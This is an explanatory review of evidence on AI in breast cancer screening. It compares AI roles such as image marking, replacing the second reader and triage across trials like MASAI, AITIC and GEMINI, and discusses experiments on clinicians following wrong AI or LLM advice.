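Most European programmes use double reading, in which two people examine each mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German programme, where two radiologists first read the images independently. If either finds them suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. British centres call the corresponding step arbitration. Some use it only when the two readers disagree, while others use it for every proposed recall.

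The second reader catches some cancers that the first overlooks but also raises more false alarms, many of which arbitration removes. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures showing that the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers from 2011 to 2016, despite double reading. Missed cancers that come to light before the next screening round are called interval cancers, and researchers have to follow the women for years to count them. Without follow-up, they can report the detection rate (cancers found per 1,000 women screened) but not how many cancers the readers missed.

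### Pooled results for each role

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies, covering about a million examinations, that compared a programme's usual reading with a workflow that included AI. They sorted the workflows into three groups:

- **Marks on the image:** radiologists see the AI's marks as they read and make every decision themselves.
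- **Independent second reader:** the AI replaces one of the two readers. In most versions a person settles its disagreements with the other.
- **Triage:** the AI's score determines how many people read the scan, if any.

In the table, a ratio of 1 means no change from usual reading. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Role | Studies | Cancers detected | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on the image | 2 | 1.31 (0.90–1.91) | 0.97 (0.72–1.31) |
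| Independent second reader | 6 | 0.98 (0.92–1.05) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Triage, all types | 5 | 1.02 (0.98–1.07) | 0.89 (0.82–0.96) |

The only statistically clear change is the fall in recalls under triage. Marks on the image have the highest detection ratio, but that estimate comes from two studies, one Spanish and one American, that each compared a clinic's results before and after it introduced the software. Non-randomised studies in general may overstate the AI's benefit. In *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026) found a detection ratio of 1.22 (1.08–1.37) in non-randomised studies and 1.13 (0.83–1.55) in randomised and paired trials. They point out that confounding would produce this pattern.

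The effect of an independent AI reader on recalls ranged from a slight fall to a 90% rise. The study with the 90% rise assumed that the clinic would recall every woman whom either the radiologist or the AI flagged, with no arbitration. Where people did arbitrate, they often had far more cases to settle. Arbitrations roughly quadrupled in an Australian study, although they fell by 21% in a Swedish one.

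The pooled triage figure combines three different arrangements. The counts that Sossavi and colleagues give for each study show them separately:

| What the AI does | Country | Scans cleared unread | Cancers: AI / usual | Recalls: AI / usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears low-risk scans | Sweden | 49% | 121 / 127 | 415 / 532 |
| Clears low-risk scans | US | 19% | 172 / 173 | 1,707 / 1,897 |
| Clears low-risk scans and recalls high-risk ones | Denmark | 63% | 779 / 791 | 2,357 / 2,898 |
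| Clears low-risk scans and recalls high-risk ones | Germany | 63% | 2,508 / 2,439 | 7,071 / 7,723 |
| Chooses one or two readers | Sweden (MASAI) | None | 244 / 203 | 861 / 817 |

Both studies in which the AI only cleared scans were simulations on past screening data. For scans the AI did not clear, the researchers kept the radiologists' original decisions, so the simulated workflow could miss cancers that the radiologists had found but could not detect additional ones. In the Swedish simulation, clearing half the scans avoided 117 recalls, 6 of which had led to a cancer diagnosis.

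An AI that also recalls women can find cancers that radiologists missed. In the German study it found 69 more cancers than usual reading did, although the comparison was with a single radiologist. The detection rates are similar partly because the researchers set the AI's thresholds to preserve each programme's existing sensitivity.

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in the same collection, shows what happens when the role changes but the software and the women stay the same. Two radiologists and an AI read the scans of 55,581 women, and the researchers compared different combinations of the three:

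| Readers | Cancers per 1,000 | Women recalled | Change in arbitrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% | – |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4.70 | 2.80% | −21% |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 4.84 | 3.10% | +38% |
| AI as the only reader | 4.43 | 1.55% | – |

Replacing one radiologist with the AI halved the reading and did not reduce detection. Adding the AI to both radiologists found the most cancers but increased recalls and arbitrations. In the last row, the AI working alone found almost as many cancers with about half the recalls, but people had probably removed many of its false alarms, because scans it flagged went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them.

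### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial was the first large randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It used Transpara, software that gives each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, so no woman got the all-clear from the AI alone. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologists also saw the AI's marks on the scan. They were to recall the 1% of women with the highest risk unless they saw an obvious false alarm.

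Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the main results. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this workflow or to standard double reading:

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

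The trial was designed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI workflow was statistically non-inferior. ecancer reported that it reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48), but these comparisons are only descriptive.

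The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it mostly reflects extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a difference of 1.4, while there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the remaining extra cancers might have been detected at the next screening round or later, and some might never have caused symptoms. Two years of follow-up can't distinguish between these possibilities.

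In the MASAI trial, radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The trial introduced the AI's marks and the choice between one and two readers together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. An experiment with planted errors in mammograms has shown that wrong marks can also do harm.

### AITIC: no reader for low-risk scans

In AITIC, a trial in Córdoba, Spain, the same version of Transpara made some decisions itself instead of only supporting radiologists. It cleared every scan with a score of 1 to 7 without a radiologist reading it, whereas in MASAI a single radiologist read scans with those scores. Two radiologists read the remaining AITIC scans with AI support.

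In this paired trial, the researchers applied both the AI strategy and standard double reading to each of the 31,301 women. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, report that the AI strategy reduced workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%. The researchers had set 5% as the largest acceptable rise in recalls, so the AI strategy failed the test of non-inferiority for recalls.

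OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary of the trial, reports that the AI strategy found 228 cancers and standard reading found 198. Recalls rose from about 1,500 to 1,720, so the 30 extra cancers came with about 190 more false alarms. Under both strategies, 13% of recalled women had cancer.

Clearing scans cannot by itself raise detection or recalls, so both increases must have come from the other part of the strategy, in which two radiologists read the remaining 11,384 scans with AI support. The increases occurred only with ordinary digital mammography. With tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, detection and recalls barely changed, although the workload fell by about the same amount.

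Standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, 11 of them in scans that the AI had cleared. The other 13 were in scans that the AI had passed to radiologists. The AI cleared 19,917 scans, so standard reading found a cancer in about one in 1,800 of them. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis scans. A programme that combined AI support with a human reading of every scan might also have found these cancers, but it would not have reduced radiologists' work in the same way.

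A Norwegian tomosynthesis simulation suggests a similar trade-off. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist could cut human reading by about 70% but miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. In AITIC, the 11 cancers in cleared scans were 5.6% of those that standard reading found.

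The paired design revealed the 11 cancers because radiologists still read the cleared scans for the other half of the comparison. It could not reveal cancers that both the AI and the standard readers missed. Following the women over time could uncover those cancers, but they would count equally against both strategies.

The trial also cannot give an interval cancer rate for each strategy. Standard reading detected the 11 cancers, so nobody could observe when the disease would have appeared if the AI had had the final say. The same problem applies in reverse to the 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found. Measuring the effect on interval cancers would require assigning some women to the AI strategy alone, as MASAI did with its own workflow.

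### What arbitration removes

When AI replaces the second reader, the outcome still depends on the people who arbitrate. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, studied arbitration using past scans from two National Health Service (NHS) centres in London. They paired the original first reader's decision with either the original second reader's decision or the output of Google's mammography AI. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The analysis covered 45,602 women.

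With 39 months of follow-up, the researchers could include interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round. In the table, "before" means that a recall by either reader counts, and "after" means the decision after arbitration. The first three rows show the share of cancers for which the woman was flagged for recall.

| | Two people: before | Two people: after | Person and AI: before | Person and AI: after |
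|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

In the AI arm, arbitration cut false alarms from about 5,300 to 1,400. It also reduced the number of women with later interval cancers whom the workflow would have recalled, from 44 to 12. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about twice as many interval cancers as the human arm. Afterwards the two arms flagged similar numbers, and their overall sensitivity (49.2% with AI, 48.0% without) and detection rates differed little.

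Arbitrators also rejected correct recalls by people. In the human arm, they dismissed 7.4% of the cancers found by the original screening and more than half of the interval cancers that a reader had flagged. The losses in the AI arm are therefore not evidence of distrust of AI alone. The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because it covers only cancers that the original readers had caught.

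Arbitration overruled 93 recalls that the AI had made correctly, in the sense that the woman had or later developed cancer. The location of the cancer was known in 84 of these cases:

| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another | 4 |
| The wrong place | 36 |

In the 36 cases in the last row, the AI correctly flagged a woman who had cancer but marked the wrong area. An arbitrator who found nothing suspicious in the marked area had good reason to reject the recall. In the other 48 cases, the AI had marked at least one cancer correctly, but an early cancer may look so much like normal tissue that a careful reader would dismiss it. Arbitrators also had earlier mammograms for three quarters of the 93 women, compared with half of all arbitrated cases in the AI arm, and often said that these had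 changed their decision.

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report different results for the same software without arbitration. Across five NHS services, the AI had higher sensitivity than the first reader (54.1% compared with 43.7%) and flagged a quarter of later interval cancers, although it marked the exact lesion in only 58% of those. Replacing the second reader with the AI appeared to raise detection by at least 17.7%, but that calculation did not include arbitration. In the study by Warren and colleagues, in which people did arbitrate, there was no significant gain.

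Arbitration also uses up some of the time that the AI saves. Warren and colleagues found that the AI halved ordinary readings but raised arbitrations by 53%. The increase was 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall. Reading time still fell by an estimated 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

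The workload also depends on the AI's threshold, and a threshold that suits old scans may not suit new ones. Kelly and colleagues ran the software in the background at two working services, using a threshold based on scans from around 2016. The software recommended recall for 11% to 12% of women, compared with 4% to 5% for the first human reader, and they had to reset the threshold after about two weeks.

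Second readers may also scrutinize an AI's reading more closely than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), second readers were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from an AI. They also dismissed 13 correct AI findings. Overall accuracy was lower when the AI read first, mainly because it raised more false alarms than the radiologists, and the second readers didn't remove them all.

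A programme could respond to an AI warning with a better test instead of a second opinion on the same image. In ScreenTrustMRI, an AI selected women at high risk whose mammograms were negative. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who had an additional MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The MRI can show a tumour that no arbitrator could have found on the mammogram, but this approach also means scanning many women who are well.

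The NHS evidence on replacing the second reader comes from past scans, and the arbitrators knew that their decisions would not affect anyone's care. England launched a trial in November 2026 that is expected to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). The trial will test AI in place of the second reader at 30 sites, according to Yesil's *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (2026).

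### GEMINI: clearing with one threshold and checking with another

GEMINI, a study in the Scottish region of Grampian, used one AI for two jobs. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) compared 17 workflows for 10,889 women. In the only workflow that ran live, the AI was used after ordinary double reading and any arbitration. It flagged scans of women whom the readers had decided not to recall, and people reviewed those scans again.

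The AI flagged 1,345 women. Reviewers recalled 55 of them, of whom 11 had cancer. Four of those 11 cases had already been through arbitration, so the AI prompted people to reverse considered decisions as well as to notice what they had overlooked. If every AI flag had led directly to a recall, about 12% of all the women screened would have been called back in addition to those already recalled.

Reviewers spent no more than 30 seconds on most of the additional reviews (848 scans) and recalled only 7 of those women, 3 of whom had cancer. They most often rejected a flag because the area looked no different from the last mammogram. The study does not yet have follow-up for interval cancers, so it is unclear how many of the 1,290 rejected flags were correct.

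Used alone, this extra check would increase recalls by 11.3% and workload by 6%. In the main workflow, de Vries and colleagues combined the check with a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader only if it agreed with the first reader that a woman needed no recall. Detection would then rise by 10.4%, recalls would stay about the same and workload would fall by up to 31%. If each additional arbitration involved three people instead of one, workload would fall by 19%.

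The AI uses a more sensitive threshold when it stands in for a second reader, so that it is less likely to confirm a decision to clear a woman with cancer. It uses a less sensitive one when it flags scans after double reading, so that reviewers have fewer false alarms to check. A person still reads every scan at least once, but the simulation assumes that first readers would be just as careful if they knew that often no one else would look at the scan.

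### Letting the AI settle uncertain cases

A radiologist could also decide alone when confident and leave the rest to the AI. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested this with four junior radiologists in Iran, who each read 300 examinations, a fifth of them with cancer. The radiologists gave an opinion, saw the AI's output and could then revise their answer. The researchers used the same readings to calculate the results of other arrangements:

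| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 54.8% | 83.6% |
| Radiologist sees the AI output | 59.0% | 82.4% |
| AI settles the radiologist's uncertain cases | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| More suspicious of the two opinions, with exceptions | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

Showing the radiologists the AI's output changed little, which suggests that they often kept their own answer. Letting the AI settle uncertain cases led to fewer misses and false alarms than the radiologists had alone. Compared with the AI alone, it led to far fewer false alarms but more misses. Taking the more suspicious opinion, a version of the either-positive rule, found the most cancers.

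The size of the improvement depends on how the researchers score a radiologist's "uncertain" answers. Under their other scoring method, radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 67.3% and a specificity of 87.3%. Letting the AI settle uncertain cases still clearly improved specificity, but it raised sensitivity by only 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The study also used four inexperienced readers and a set of scans with so many cancers that it is a weak basis for predicting results in a screening programme.

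### Errors removed and added by each role

The same AI output can correct an error in one role and cause an error in another, depending on who acts on it and whether anyone checks it.

| Role of the AI | Errors it can remove | Errors it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Marks findings for readers | Misses, when a mark points to an overlooked cancer | False alarms from wrong marks, and misses when readers take an unmarked scan as safe |
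| Replaces the second reader | Misses by the first reader, if arbitration accepts the AI's recall | Misses of cancers that only the replaced reader would have found |
| Checks scans after double reading | Misses by both readers, if reviewers accept the flag | False alarms that reviewers accept |
| Chooses one or two readers | False alarms that only a second reader would have raised | Misses that only a second reader would have caught |
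| Clears low-risk scans | False alarms that readers would have raised on those scans | Misses that no reader can catch |
| Recalls women with high-risk scans | Misses of cancers that readers or arbitrators would have dismissed | False alarms that no reader can stop |
| Settles uncertain cases | Misses and false alarms by an unsure reader, when the AI is right | Misses and false alarms, when the AI is wrong and the reader would have been right |

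The two roles in which the AI acts without a reader differ in how soon anyone discovers a mistake. If the AI recalls a healthy woman, further tests will normally show that she is well, though she will have gone through them and the worry needlessly. If it clears a woman with cancer, the error may stay hidden until she has symptoms or attends the next round, two or three years later. Sossavi, Roy and Molière recommend auditing interval cancers when a programme clears scans automatically. Radiologists could also read a random sample of cleared scans, but the sample would have to be large, because at the rate in AITIC, double reading of 10,000 cleared scans would uncover only five or six cancers.

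## What experts do when the AI output is wrong

When a radiologist makes the final decision, a wrong AI output harms the patient only if the radiologist accepts it. Routine records seldom show how often that happens, because they don't include what the radiologist would have decided without the AI. Researchers therefore run experiments on cases whose correct answers they know. They make the AI output wrong for some cases and compare how experts perform with correct output, wrong output, and no output.

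### How to read a planted-error experiment

Suppose doctors diagnose 75% of cases correctly by themselves, 85% when the AI is right and 55% when it is wrong. Wrong output then lowers their accuracy by 20 percentage points compared with no AI. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong output is 30 points, because it also includes the 10 points that right output adds. Experimenters often report only this larger gap. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, for example, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision support tool suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one.

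Whether the AI helps also depends on how often it is wrong. If half its output were wrong, the doctors in this example would be right 70% of the time, less often than without the AI. If 5% were wrong, they would be right 83.5% of the time, and the AI would clearly help them, even though they responded to errors in the same way. The AI stops helping once a third of its output is wrong.

Experimenters commonly plant errors in a quarter to a half of the cases because a lower error rate would require far more cases or participants. These experiments can show that experts are susceptible to wrong output and roughly how much each error worsens their decisions under test conditions, but not whether the AI does more good than harm in a clinic.

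Each AI error may also do a different amount of harm in practice than in experiments. People may grow suspicious when they see many errors in an hour, but stop checking when they see one a month. Planted errors can fall on easy cases that a real AI would get right. If a real AI fails mostly on cases that are hard for everyone, the expert would often have been wrong anyway, so following the AI does less harm.

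Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, avoided planting errors by using an AI that performed poorly on its own. It was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations of arms and hands. Student and qualified radiographers (the staff who take X-rays) first gave their own opinion and then saw the AI's. The table shows how often they were right:

| | Before seeing the AI's diagnosis | After |
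|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Across both groups, right output produced a statistically significant gain, but the loss from wrong output wasn't significant. The losses were small compared with those in most planted-error experiments, perhaps because participants had already committed to an answer. Their trust in AI also fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale after only three examinations each. Without AI help, both groups were more accurate on the examinations the AI got wrong than on the others, so its errors weren't concentrated on the examinations people found hardest. But 43% of participants viewed the images on a mobile phone, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how people would perform in hospital work.

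Evidence from working clinics is rare. Reviewers examined 1,469 consultations at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya and judged that an LLM had given actively harmful advice in 115 of them, or 7.8%. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that 67 of those 115 recommendations appeared in the final notes. Clinicians therefore let through more than half of the harmful advice, although some may have planned the same treatment before they saw it. In 118 other consultations an existing risk to the patient was fully removed. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days.

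### How much experience protects

In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. The radiologists assigned each one a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from no abnormality to a strong suspicion of cancer. They believed that the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

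| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost equally well, so an employer who watched them work with a reliable AI could not have told who would cope when it failed. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

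These drops of 37 to 60 points compare accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right with accuracy when it was wrong, so they overstate the harm relative to reading without AI. Some wrong categories are neither misses nor false alarms, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 cases is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The experiment is stronger evidence that experience helps than it is a guide to how many AI errors experienced radiologists would fail to catch in a screening programme.

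### Doctors trained to question an LLM

Training in the weaknesses of AI might help in the same way as experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues published in *NEJM AI*, tested doctors who had such training. The 44 participants, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary reference material.

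Half the doctors, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's six recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of them. Three doctors who didn't know each participant's group scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps proposed.

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in 3 of 6 | Adjusted difference |
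|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The doctors could choose whether to use the AI. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% in each group consulted it, so errors in the advice didn't make the doctors less likely to use it.

The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases. If the three wrong recommendations caused all of it, each lowered the score on its case by about 28 points. If an LLM were wrong in only one case in 20, its errors would then lower the average score by 1.4 points, which the benefit of its correct advice could easily outweigh.

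The trial also doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have done worse. No group worked without AI, so the harm compared with unaided diagnosis is unknown.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in response to the trial that wrong information from any source has this effect. If they are right, a textbook with the same three errors would have lowered the scores just as much, and the result isn't specific to AI. The trial can't test this because all the wrong advice came from ChatGPT.

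Doctors who follow wrong AI advice may be deferring to automation, or they may be just as easily misled by bad advice from a human. To find out which, researchers could give doctors identical advice, some of it wrong, and tell them, at random, that it came from an AI or from a human expert. A third group would get no advice, as a baseline. Doctors would be deferring to automation if the wrong advice did more damage under the AI label, and responding to bad advice in general if the damage was equal.

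In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed eight chest X-rays, each with advice, to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at such images but have less training in them. Human experts had written all the advice, and it was wrong for two of the eight images. The researchers labelled the advice as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist, and half the study's comparisons were based on this label.

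Doctors in both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the label made no significant difference. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, at least for short advice about an X-ray. An LLM can also argue for its answer in fluent prose, and Sánchez notes that no study in his review directly tested whether this makes people more likely to follow it. The X-ray experiment had no group without advice, so it compares the effects of the two labels but doesn't show how much wrong advice reduces the accuracy of a doctor who would otherwise have worked alone.

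The effect matters for anyone deploying an AI system, even if it isn't specific to AI. A doctor usually asks a colleague for advice after looking at a case, and the two can discuss it, whereas an AI can present its answer before the doctor has formed a view.

Averages hide large differences between individuals. In the X-ray experiment, 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% gave the right one both times. Among the other doctors, 42% were wrong both times and 17% were right both times. Each person received wrong advice only twice, so some would have landed in either group by chance. None of the personal characteristics that Gaube and colleagues measured predicted who was susceptible to wrong advice.

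Doubting the advice didn't reliably stop people from following it. The radiologists rated advice as worse when it was labeled as AI, but the label didn't change their accuracy. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with an experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists mostly kept their own view when given AI advice. Specialists judging images in their own field may have firmer opinions than nurses reading short written cases.

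Unlike the others, the 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues compared AI-assisted work with unaided work. It tested 457 clinicians with a systematically biased AI, meaning one whose errors followed a consistent pattern. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that the AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points, and that explaining its output with marked images gave no significant protection. The drop is measured from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, so all of it counts as harm.

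### When outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians can sometimes discover an AI's mistakes from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would do so. In two online experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, an AI labelled 30 fictitious patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

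In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each type of patient. The correct rating was the difference in recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | Drug works | Drug does nothing |
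|---|---|---|
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the average physician left 13 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, compared with 3 of the others. Since treatment raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, the false label led to about five fewer recoveries in that group. Physicians who considered the AI more reliable, or who liked AI more in general, were no more likely to follow the labels.

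Physicians who follow a label also see less evidence against it. If they rarely give the drug to "low sensitivity" patients, they have few chances to see those patients recover on it. In both experiments, those who treated more of these patients rated the drug as more effective for them, although a correlation can't show which caused the other.

Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI. In the first experiment, though, each physician saw fairly weak evidence against the labels, because they treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With numbers that small, chance alone would make the two recovery rates differ by 15 points or more roughly 30% of the time. The physicians also had no other knowledge of the disease or the drug, and nobody had told them the AI might be unreliable, so some deference was reasonable.

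The ratings in the second experiment are harder to defend, because the physicians rated the drug well above zero even though treated and untreated patients recovered equally often. But the AI may not have caused this mistake. People often overrate useless treatments when most patients get better anyway, and no group judged the drug without labels. The labels did clearly cause the gap of about 20 points between the two types of patient. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, using a classification they didn't attribute to an AI. This again fits the reply to Qazi and colleagues.

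### From classifying a finding to choosing what to do

An expert can resist a wrong output when interpreting a finding and still follow it when deciding what to do next. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, measured the two steps separately. They gave 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) written reports of 15 fictional breast cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points in half the evaluations. The residents assigned a BI-RADS category and then chose between routine screening, early follow-up, more imaging and a biopsy.

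| | Estimate right | Estimate wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents: category correct | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage residents: management correct | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents: category correct | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced residents: management correct | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Wrong estimates barely affected the advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging. Among the early-stage residents, correct classification fell by 19 points and correct management by 32. When residents classified a finding correctly despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the management to follow the estimate in 19.4% of evaluations. A hospital that audited only classifications would count these evaluations as correct.

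Dusunceli Atman and colleagues interpret this as residents handing over responsibility for the decision that has consequences. They support this by reporting that the opposite combination, a wrong category with the right management, occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. That figure doesn't fit their totals. When the estimates were wrong, residents chose the right category 93 times out of 150 and the right management 101 times. If about 18 of the 93 (19.4%) had the wrong management, the opposite combination must have occurred about 26 times, more often than the first.

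The 19.4% therefore shows that a correct reading doesn't guarantee a correct decision, but it doesn't show that wrong estimates mainly affect the second step. The residents also never recorded a plan before seeing the estimate, so some might have chosen the wrong management anyway. Management accuracy fell more among early-stage residents, which is better evidence that the stage matters, though it comes from ten people who read text instead of images.

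The residents did notice that something was wrong. Their median confidence in the estimate was 4 out of 5 when it was right and 2 when it was wrong. Advanced residents gave wrong estimates a 1 and early-stage residents gave them a 3, which suggests that the early-stage residents had doubts but weren't sure enough to act on them.

### AI misses and AI false alarms

A wrong output can push an expert towards a miss or a false alarm. In the breast-imaging experiment, correct management among early-stage residents fell from 92% to 48% for cancers when the AI gave a low estimate, and from 76% to 48% for benign findings when it gave a high one. The drop was larger for cancers, but each percentage comes from only 25 evaluations, and the residents' tendency to follow wrong estimates didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of case.

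The residents received explicit estimates that the risk was low or high. But when software that marks suspicious areas misses one, it usually shows nothing. In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues studied how this affected people reading mammograms with an early version of such software. Readers who saw the software's output detected fewer cancers than a separate group who read the same images without it. The difference was greatest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly, so a missing mark made readers less likely to find the cancer than they would have been without the software.

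The set contained an unusually large number of cancers that the software had failed to mark, and because different people read with and without it, some of the difference could have come from the readers themselves. *Automation bias in action*, a 2026 experiment by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, removed the second problem by having the same ten people each read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers came from the British screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience, and the researchers tracked their eye movements.

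For cancers that the AI missed, mammogram readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in these cases readers fixed their gaze on fewer areas and for less time. Correct output didn't change how they searched, presumably because it directed them to areas they would have checked anyway.

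Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the same readers maintained good specificity when the AI marked something harmless, and concludes that a scan without prompts may carry the highest risk of a missed cancer. False prompts still take time. Examinations with four or more prompts took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for those with none.

A likely reason for the asymmetry is that a mark shows the reader where to check, so she can look there and dismiss it. To catch something the AI missed, she has to search the whole image as if there were no AI, which loses much of the time it was supposed to save. Long experience seems to offer less protection here than it did in the experiments by Dratsch and by Dusunceli Atman, although no study has tested both kinds of error in the same way across levels of experience.

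Practice may widen the difference between how well experts reject false alarms and how well they catch misses. In the earlier example of 1,000 women, software with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% raised 99 false alarms and missed one cancer. A radiologist who used it would get much practice at rejecting false alarms and almost none at catching misses. She would also find out about her own false alarms much sooner than about her misses.

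Whether the software is still worth using depends on how many more cancers its correct marks help readers find. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100 cancers and readers respond as they did in the eye-tracking experiment. They would find about 7 of those 10 unaided and about 4 with the software. Its marks would have to help them find at least three more of the other 90 cancers to make up the loss.

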